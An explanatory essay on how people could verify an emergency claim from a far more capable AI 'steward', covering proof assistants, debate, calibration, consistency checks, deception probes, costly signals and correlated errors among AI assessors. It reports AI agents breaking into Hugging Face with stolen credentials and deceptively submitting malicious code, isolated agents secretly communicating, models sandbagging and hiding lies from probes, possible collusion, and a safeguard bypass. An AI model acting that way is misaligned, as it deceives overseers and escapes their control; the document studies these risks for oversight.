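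Nine mathematicians had to verify OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture by reading it. A *proof assistant* is a program that can check proofs mechanically. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. Fatigue and the prover's eloquence don't affect the result. A reader who trusts the program needs to read only the theorem.

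In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If Lean accepts a proof, readers can rely on its deductions at once. For the other results, they have to wait for mathematicians to work through the arguments.

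An accepted proof establishes only the theorem as written. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal statement may not match the ordinary claim it is supposed to represent. Suppose the steward offers a formal proof that no member of the group can leave the city once the police have closed the roads. If its definition of "leave" covers only travel by road vehicle, the proof can be valid even though the group could still leave by train.

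Contradictory assumptions are another danger. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if one assumption implies that the flat was empty on Monday and another implies that it was occupied, the program will accept a proof of any conclusion. The verifier would therefore have to read the definitions and assumptions very carefully. Ideally, people who do not work for the steward would write them.

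That would still be far less work than following the whole argument. If 270 of the steward's 300 steps are pure deduction, a machine could check them and leave only 30 that might be wrong. By the earlier calculation, this would raise the chance that the whole argument is sound from about 5% to 74%.

### Why a threat assessment rarely has this form

The verifier can't settle most questions about the group by checking deductions. A conference timetable is free of clashes exactly when it meets every item on a complete list of requirements, but nobody has such a list for the claim that some people are planning an attack. Even if the verifier confirmed that twenty suspicious deliveries all took place, the recipients might have ordered the goods for something harmless, such as brewing beer.

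It helps to make the steward label each step of its argument by kind.

| Kind of step | Example | How others could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | If the van left at noon and drove for an hour, it arrived at one | A proof assistant | The departure time |
| Record | A courier delivered a sprayer on 3 May | Compare it with the courier's own copy | Someone else ordered the sprayer |
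| Measurement | The culture infects human cells | Tests by independent laboratories | Someone planted the culture |
| Interpretation | "See you Friday" refers to the release | No mechanical test | Friends are meeting for dinner |

A proof assistant can confirm what follows from a sensor reading, but it takes the reading as a premise. Likewise, it could check a forecast of how many people would fall ill at a given infection rate, but not the rate itself.

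The steward could express an interpretation as a probability, for example a 97% chance that "Friday" means the release. A machine could then check how the steward combined that figure with its other estimates. But the check wouldn't show that 97% was right, and the formal calculation might make a guess look more rigorous than it is. An emergency claim usually depends on several such guesses about what people intend.

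### Setting one AI against another

*Debate* is a procedure for questions like these, where no exact test exists. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even if the judge could never have found it alone. Courts appoint security-cleared advocates to argue against the government in the same hope. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, as happens when a verifier can question only the steward.

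*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a large piece of software. One AI writes it, and another objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second objects to one step, which depends on outside code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of that code is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest. In the pathogen case, a dispute over 300 inferences might similarly narrow to the date on one invoice.

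"AI Safety via Debate", the 2018 paper that first proposed debate, proved that a judge could settle problems far too hard for him to solve alone, as long as both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an *obfuscated argument*, in which everyone may know there is a mistake but nobody can find it.

The standard example uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If he challenges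 one at random, he will probably pick a true statement and lose. If he picks the false one, his opponent divides that range into ten again. After three rounds, he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the false statement every time.

The steward could make the same kind of argument about intentions. It might claim that the group's purchases have no innocent explanation and divide the possible explanations into thousands of cases. Its opponent might be confident that some innocent explanation is true, because real plots are so rare, yet have no idea which. Researchers first ran into obfuscated arguments in practice, while testing debate.

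### Making the claimant find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by giving the two AI systems different jobs. In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover makes the argument and the estimator says how likely its parts are to be true:

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them, and for each way in which some could be true and others false.
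3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points when the next round, or the person's judgment at the end, moves the probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when the probability moves the other way.

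In the prime number example, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that there is no chance that all ten contain none. To score, the prover would have to know which of the 90% figures was wrong, and it cannot find the factor either. An error that nobody can locate now counts against the side that made the argument, so the honest side no longer has to find it.

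This protection can also work against true claims, because an estimator could defeat a good argument by slightly doubting every part of it. The prover is sure it can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ.

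Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug show it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that conclusion would require errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on 20 steps that must all be correct, one error can overturn it, so ρ is 20. The theory guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ raised to a power that grows with the number of rounds, so for a fragile argument the reward quickly becomes tiny as rounds are added.

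The procedure's soundness does not depend on stability, so it still rejects a fragile argument for a false claim. But it may also reject a true emergency if the only argument for it is a long chain of fragile inferences. That bias seems acceptable when the claimant is asking for power, and it gives an honest steward a reason to look for several separate lines of evidence. But if only one informant's phrase points to Friday, the steward may have no stable argument to offer.

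Some limits of the soundness result matter more for a steward than for the researchers' intended use, training AI systems on many questions. The estimator wins on average over many questions, but a steward might tell the truth about every small matter and lie about one city. The proof also constructs the estimator only after the prover's strategy is fixed, and a steward could change its strategy after seeing the estimator.

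The estimator's work also grows very quickly with q, the number of smaller claims in each round. The limit on its size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The estimator uses the prover's abilities, so people would need an AI roughly comparable to the steward and willing to oppose it. If that AI shared the steward's errors, it might not object to a false claim.

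An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error. Experts can evidently miss errors in a proof, even one about methods for catching them.

### How judges have done

Experiments with real judges give debate some support, but the gains are modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Human judges chose the statement they believed, read a short debate between two copies of a strong AI system, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject.

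Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy version, where one AI argued for a single answer that might be true or false, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the judges who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only about nine points ahead of the others. Guessing would have scored 50%, so a verifier who was right 58% of the time would give a city little protection.

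Three quarters of the final answers that judges gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but these made up fewer than 30% of all judgments. When the researchers combined several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings. When given no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models.

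*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

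The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested its objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's objection, which it summarised as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect a similar pattern from a tired official who hears two experts disagree.

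In these experiments, a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. If this holds more widely, a verifier with three days should spend them testing the critic's best objection and could skip further rounds of argument.

Elasky and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, debate beat consultancy most clearly when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, and that the advantage shrank when he could read it too. Part of debate's success therefore seems to come from revealing hidden facts, which helps with the access gap, but the comprehension gap is a harder test. The gains on programming and logic problems are encouraging because those judges could see everything. However, a critic can prove a program wrong with one input that makes it fail, but would have nothing as decisive to use against the steward's reading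 of "See you Friday."

### When the claimant is much stronger than the judge

All these experiments used claimants built to be helpful and only moderately better than their judges. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as that difference grows. According to the summary by Elasky and colleagues, the study measured oversight in four games, including debate, the hidden-identity game mafia and a game about hidden flaws in code, with differences in strength expressed on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. For a given difference, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

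A steward's overseers could measure this decline. They could run debates about old cases whose answers they know, with increasingly strong AI systems, and record how often the judge is right at each level. If accuracy fell to chance well before the strongest system, they would know not to rely on debate with the steward. If it stayed high, they could rely on debate only by assuming that it would stay high for systems stronger than any they could test.

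Exact checks do not decline in this way. A wrong product of two tables fails Freivalds' test at least half the time no matter who supplied it, provided the person carries out the test correctly and the prover cannot predict the random list. So the verifier has good reason to insist that the steward put as much of its case as possible into a form that allows such checks, and to be suspicious if the steward always says that the most important steps cannot be put in that form.

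## Judging whether the steward is honest

Some steps in the steward's argument, such as its reading of "See you Friday", cannot be checked exactly. The verifier can still ask whether the steward usually gets such things right and reports them truthfully. People do this whenever they rely on a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow. Plato's *Charmides* discusses how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

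### What a novice can learn about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own that he trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

| Evidence | How it can mislead | In the steward's case |
|---|---|---|
| How well each expert argues | Coaching can make a speaker seem better informed | The steward could out-argue almost anyone |
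| Agreement from other experts | Followers may only repeat their leader | Other AI systems may repeat the steward |
| Appraisals and credentials | They are only as good as the appraisers | Nobody has the expertise to certify a superintelligence |
| Interests and biases | A whole field may share a bias | The steward would gain power |
| Past record | It may be hard to obtain | Plenty of small predictions, few or none about catastrophes |

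A novice who cannot judge the experts' premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies might indicate expertise, but he considers this a much weaker sign. It is probably worthless with an AI, since speed explained most of the AI systems' lead in the persuasion experiments.

Interests can distort a conclusion even when nobody lies. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. By the same reasoning, the steward's claim that it needs a power deserves less belief than a claim that it doesn't.

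Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, because the novice can check them without becoming an expert. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist could judge this when Goldman wrote, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things probably knows something that others don't, especially if there were many possible wrong answers. For example, a doctor who picks the one medicine that works from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

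The steward could build up a record by predicting each week which parcels contain banned chemicals. Customs officers would then open the parcels to check. Easy predictions prove little, so the novice would still need someone to compare the steward's results with those of a simple rule, such as suspecting every parcel from a particular sender.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose two systems forecast whether each of 20 parcels contains banned chemicals, and ten do.

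| System | Forecasts | What the officers found | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every parcel | Chemicals in 10 of the 20 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for ten parcels, 10% for the other ten | Chemicals in 9 of the first ten and 1 of the others | 0.09 |

Both systems are calibrated, but only B's forecasts help the officers choose which parcels to open. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

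A record of this kind would help the verifier judge the steward's interpretations. If the steward is 97% sure that "Friday" means the release, the verifier can look up how often it was right about earlier ambiguous messages when it was 97% sure. If it was right in only 150 out of 200 cases, he should treat the 97% as closer to 75%.

### A perfect record until the lie

A steward that wanted power would have good reason to tell the truth about parcels, because doing so would earn it the trust it needed later. If it planned to deceive people only when the stakes were highest, its record would match an honest steward's until the day it lied. Before then, a record of any length would be equally likely from either steward, so its likelihood ratio would be 1.

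Checking more predictions of the same kind would not solve this. If the verifier checks 1,000 predictions and finds no lies, he can be fairly confident that the steward lies in fewer than about 0.3% of predictions *of that kind*. But he has no such sample for catastrophes, which on the earlier assumption occur about once in 830 years.

Overseers could stage false emergencies to see whether the steward exaggerates them. This might catch a careless steward, but today's AI agents already often notice when people are testing them. A track record is therefore good evidence of the steward's competence but much weaker evidence of its honesty.

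### Looking for contradictions

When nobody knows the right answer yet, the verifier can compare the steward's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for systems that surpass the people examining them. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the verifier cannot tell which.

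They tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. When a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. The researchers rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The score shifted by more than 0.05 in about 20% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before scoring a position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of about three to seven. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

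A system can be far better than its examiners and still make mistakes that a beginner would recognise. However, Fluri and colleagues found that fixing one kind of contradiction may not fix others. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. When the researchers told it to consider both questions together, this fell to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. A steward could likewise learn to pass only the checks its overseers use.

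*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from them. As a simplified example, suppose the steward thinks there is a 60% chance of a release by Friday and a 60% chance of no release. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a release by Friday, and 60p for another that pays £1 if there isn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects £1.20, pays out £1 and keeps 20p whether or not there is a release. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), earlier research found that forecasters' consistency predicts their accuracy.

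The verifier can also ask for an estimate both directly and in parts. Suppose the steward gives a 30% chance that a courier belongs to the group, and an 80% chance of a release if he does and 10% if he doesn't. Its overall estimate of a release should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If it says 60% when asked directly, at least one of its estimates is wrong.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models problems like this, asking each question in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a small gap did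 not guarantee a right answer. On Potash's scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times further from the truth than from one another.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing contradictions from forecasts can leave most of the error in place. The researchers applied a mathematical adjustment to a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts of real events. It eliminated every contradiction of the kinds they measured, but improved the Brier score by less than 3%. A language model without special training also eliminated them all, but made the score 4% worse. Training a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

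This suggests that a verifier who finds a contradiction should ask to see the steward's reasons for both answers and find out where they diverge. Simply asking the steward to correct its numbers would remove the warning sign and might leave the error.

Some apparent contradictions will be innocent. The steward might put the chance of a release at 90% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday because the group noticed the verifier's inquiries and changed its plans. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle predictions that affect what happens. They also hope that consistency checks might expose lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This seems reasonable for people, who have to remember what they made up. But a superintelligence might find it almost as easy to keep a false story consistent, so passing the checks would be weak evidence of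 honesty.

### Reading beliefs from inside the system

Even if the steward's answers are consistent, its internal workings may contain information it has not disclosed. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

One approach is to train a second program, a reporter, to turn the steward's internal state into answers to people's questions. The trainers reward it for correct answers, but they can only mark questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a reporter that gives the answer the steward believes scores as well as one that gives the answer a careful human would reach, so people can't tell from training alone which reporter they have. Their answers differ only when the human would be wrong. If the steward had planted the culture in the flat, the first reporter would reveal this, but the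 second would answer that the group had grown it, because that is what the inspectors would think.

A *deception probe* is meant to detect dishonesty from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Researchers record the activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then look for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for dishonest answers. They can then flag new statements for which this sum is high.

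Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested such alarms on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic ones, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When they set the alarm to go off in 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still thought this too weak for a robust defence.

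Suppose these error rates applied to the steward. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance that the steward would invent a threat this month reduced the probability that a reported threat was real to about 0.9%. If a probe that catches 95% of lies did not flag the report, that probability would rise to about 5.9%. With a perfect probe, it would rise only to 8.7%, because the steward could still be honestly mistaken.

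The rates may not apply to the steward, for several reasons. The model in that study came out in 2024 and is much weaker than today's best systems. The researchers measured false alarms on ordinary conversations, whereas the steward would be talking about pathogens and plots. Probes may also carry over poorly from one system to another, as the detectors for "quirky" models did.

Training a probe for the steward would be difficult, because people would need examples of its lies and could only supply ones they had recognised. Its lies about matters beyond human understanding might produce different internal activity from those examples. The steward might also learn to hide its lies from the probe, particularly if its makers retrained it whenever the probe flagged one, since that retraining could reward lies the probe missed. The overseers should therefore keep the probe out of the steward's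 training and outside its control.

Nobody knows how often a probe would miss a superintelligence's lies. If it missed 95% of them, finding no lie would be almost no evidence that the steward was honest. Flagging a possible lie would be more useful, because even an unreliable probe can give the verifier a reason to examine one part of the claim more closely.

### Why a promise proves nothing

The verifier can also learn something from what the steward is willing to give up. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that the steward is honest and a 10% chance that it wants control of the city for its own ends. If the steward promises to use its new powers only to stop the outbreak, his estimate should stay at 90%, because a dishonest steward would lose nothing by making the same promise.

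If the verifier instead offers strict terms, with police doing the searching and the powers covering only three buildings, an honest steward would probably accept because it could still stop the group. A dishonest steward would lose most of what it wanted under those terms. The percentages below are assumptions.

| What the steward does | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Probability that it is honest afterwards |
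|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to behave well | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Accepts the strict terms | 90% | 30% | 96% |
| Refuses them | 10% | 70% | 56% |

A refusal does not prove dishonesty, because the group might have a fourth building. But the steward's decision about the terms gives the verifier some evidence about its honesty, which its promise does not.

### How a leader can show good faith

Posner and Vermeule, best known for arguing that courts should defer to the executive in emergencies, apply this reasoning in *The Credible Executive* (2007) to a president whom the public does not trust. They call a president well motivated if he chooses the policies that voters would choose if they knew what he knows. An ill-motivated president can say the same things as a well-motivated one, so voters may refuse a good president powers they would want him to have. Posner and Vermeule consider this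 as serious a danger as trusting a bad president.

In 1998, for example, President Clinton ordered missile strikes in Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Three days earlier he had admitted to an affair, and opponents accused him of trying to distract the public. The threat from al-Qaeda was real, but doubts about his motives made it harder for him to act against the group.

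The remedy is for a well-motivated president to do things that would hurt an ill-motivated one more. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they could have exposed any misuse of his powers. Posner and Vermeule suggest that before the 2003 invasion, George W. Bush could have appointed a respected commission to examine the evidence of Iraqi weapons and publicly promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He could still have broken the promise, but doing so would have badly damaged him politically.

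Posner and Vermeule also consider *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault. Officials had said that a surveillance programme covered only calls with one end abroad. A president who meant this could let anyone sue if the government had examined a purely domestic call. The court would need to establish only that the government had examined such a call, without judging secret reasons or good intentions. But Posner and Vermeule see serious problems with this. The president would probably need Congress to authorise such lawsuits, and damages paid from public funds may not deter officials.

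Each of these measures makes a president more credible by taking away some of his control. A good president might refuse them for that reason, and a bad one could use it as an excuse. But Posner and Vermeule argue that accepting them is still a useful signal, because a president who does so is more likely to be well motivated.

### What an AI could give up

The steward could accept a narrower power, such as permission to search three buildings instead of a whole city. A steward that wants the city now would lose a lot by accepting, but one that can wait would lose much less. Posner and Vermeule concede that many dictators have been far-sighted, and an AI that does not age might be more patient than any of them. If a patient, dishonest steward would accept the terms 85% of the time, seeing a steward accept them would raise the probability that it is honest only from 90% to 90.5%.

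The steward could also leave the emergency measures to other people. Police would conduct the searches, a court would control the roads, and the steward would only supply information. This might slow the response, but a steward that only wants to stop the outbreak should otherwise lose little. The arrangement also protects the city if the verifier has misread the steward, because a dishonest steward would have less power to abuse. This reduces q, the chance in the threshold formula that the suspension leads to a permanent seizure of power. The steward could still influence events by choosing which addresses to report, so the police should be free to ignore its suggestions.

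Penalties are harder to agree on in advance. If the steward lost its emergency role whenever a threat turned out to be false, an honest steward would be punished for most of its alarms, since about nine in ten are false in the first example. This would discourage true warnings. And if nobody falls ill, people may not know whether the threat was real. It would be better to tie the penalty to a specific fact that the steward claims to know and others can check, such as whether the flat contains a living culture. People would also need to be able to impose the penalty without the steward's cooperation, because a steward that had already taken control could ignore it.

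It is unclear what else would count as a loss to an AI. A fine probably would not, unless it needed the money. The threat of shutdown matters only to a system that wants to keep running or needs to for some other goal. Losing its reputation matters only if it expects to need people's trust again. People can guess what a president would hate to lose because they know roughly what politicians want. To make the same guess about the steward, they would already have to know its goals, which are what they are trying to discover.

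Permanently giving up power is the most promising signal of good faith because judging it does not require knowing the steward's goals. Whatever a steward wants control for, it loses something when it gives up control for good. Accepting a temporary restriction, such as a 30-day limit, is a much weaker signal.

If the people writing the steward's rules let it choose whether to accept strict terms, its choice gives them some evidence about its motives. Making the terms compulsory removes that evidence, since honest and dishonest stewards must both comply, but the city gets the protection every time. Compulsory terms seem better, because a patient steward's choice would reveal so little.

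These signals also cannot expose a steward that lies for reasons it thinks are good. For example, it might expect people to hesitate and so falsely claim that ordinary arrests would fail. It would still let police carry out the searches and give up every power afterward. To catch the lie, the verifier would have to find out what ordinary arrests could have achieved.

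## Independent assessors and shared mistakes

An *independent assessor* is a person, body or AI system that examines the steward's claim without depending on the steward for data, methods, appointment or funds. For example, the verifier might ask a retired detective or a second AI system what ordinary arrests could achieve. If the assessor agrees with the steward, the verifier has more reason to believe the claim. The strength of that reason depends on how often the assessor and the steward would make the same mistake.

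### What a second opinion adds

In the earlier example, the steward's claim alone raised the probability of a real threat to 8.7%. Suppose a second AI system always detects a real threat and raises a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is none. If its errors are independent of the steward's, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability to about 90%.

Suppose the assessor repeats half of the steward's false alarms, perhaps because both systems learned from the same books that certain purchases are suspicious. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the probability of a real emergency rises to about 16%. It would confirm about 500 of the steward's roughly 1,000 false alarms in a million months, compared with about 10 for an assessor whose errors were unrelated to the steward's.

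| Share of the steward's false alarms that the assessor repeats | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 100 | 90% |
| 5% | 20 | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 49% |
| 50% | 2 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 8.7% |

Overseers would not see this problem in the assessor's record. The steward raises false alarms in only 0.1% of quiet months, so if the assessor repeats half of them, they add only 0.05 percentage points to its 1% false-alarm rate. To measure the overlap, overseers would have to test the assessor on cases the steward got wrong, and there are few of those if the steward rarely errs.

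More assessors help only if they err on different cases. If ten assessors each repeated a different random half of the steward's false alarms, their unanimity would raise the probability that the emergency is real to about 99%, but it would stay at 16% if they all repeated the same half.

### Six kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent in some ways and not in others, so the verifier should ask about each separately.

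An assessor needs evidence chosen by someone other than the claimant. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the public had to rely on that statement because the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

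In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators used another OpenAI model to read the agents' records. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

Systems with similar training may find the same wrong answers convincing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers. It marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

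An assessor who depends on being invited back may soften a report. The Hugging Face investigators stand by their conclusions, but they disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

*Funding.* Money can have a similar effect, as it seems to have done in the company-sponsored cancer drug research that Goldman cited.

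An assessor who finds a fault must be free to tell someone who can act on it. In 2002, senators who had read the dissents on Iraqi weapons could not tell voters which agencies disagreed.

A steward's rules could establish in advance, for example, that a court appoints the assessors, that a fund outside the steward's control pays them, and that nobody can stop them from publishing a verdict.

### Measuring shared mistakes

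Independence of training is the hardest of the six to arrange, but researchers can measure how alike two models' mistakes are. They first have to allow for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A simple measure of similarity is:

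(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they match as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always match. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They used it to compare nine AI judges with 39 models whose answers the judges marked without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy.

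The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and the researchers could not say what caused the trend.

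Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) later reached a similar conclusion in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and calculated that together the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This matches a standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the correlation. By that formula, even a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

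Even a correlation of 0.21 would matter a great deal for rare errors. If the false alarms of the steward and the assessor in the example had that correlation, the assessor would repeat about 67% of the steward's false alarms, and its agreement would raise the probability that the emergency is real only to about 12%. Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on ordinary judgments would hold for false alarms about catastrophes.

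*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the answers of 32 AI judges with human answers on three sets of language problems. All 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 problems in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such problems would have been less than one in each set. Some problems may have been hard for every judge, and the human answer may occasionally be wrong when all 32 judges disagree with it.

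### Rivals, older systems and mixed panels

A rival company's AI system could serve as an assessor. Its makers have a reason to look for faults, but they might also gain from discrediting a true warning, and their system could still make the same mistakes as the steward. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when they tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well at resisting some attempts to get around their safeguards.

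Another advantage of an older system is that the steward could not have influenced its training, provided people sealed a copy before the steward existed. It might also share fewer of the steward's mistakes, but Goel and colleagues did not test this because they compared only models of similar accuracy. Suppose an older system recognises only 60% of real threats but repeats just 5% of the steward's false alarms. Its agreement would raise the probability of a real threat from 8.7% to about 53%, far more than agreement from the abler assessor that repeats half of them. Its disagreement would be weaker evidence, lowering the probability to 3.8%, because it misses so many real threats.

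Narrower systems may still share the steward's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models built for judging and found that they tended to make mistakes in the same places as general-purpose models. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and some of what counted as mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human markers. A narrow program would probably help more if it used different evidence from the steward. For example, one that analysed only air samples could not misread the group's messages as the steward might.

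A mixed panel of people and AI systems might have more varied blind spots. In the debate experiments, panels of different models corrected more errors than panels of copies of one model. The people should write down their views before they see the AI systems' verdicts, because otherwise they may simply defer to those verdicts. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a voting method on trusted examples before using it on new cases.

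Assessors might also agree because they are colluding. Two AI systems could collude by exchanging messages, or each might approve the other's false claims because it expected the same in return. This would be harder to detect than a shared mistake, since the systems could collude on only the one claim that mattered. Overseers can keep the systems apart, mix in cases whose answers they know, and reward each system for exposing the other. But keeping the systems apart is hard. Before the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined in.

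### The Hugging Face investigation

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they examined that attack as outsiders. Two of them worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices and then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

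They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

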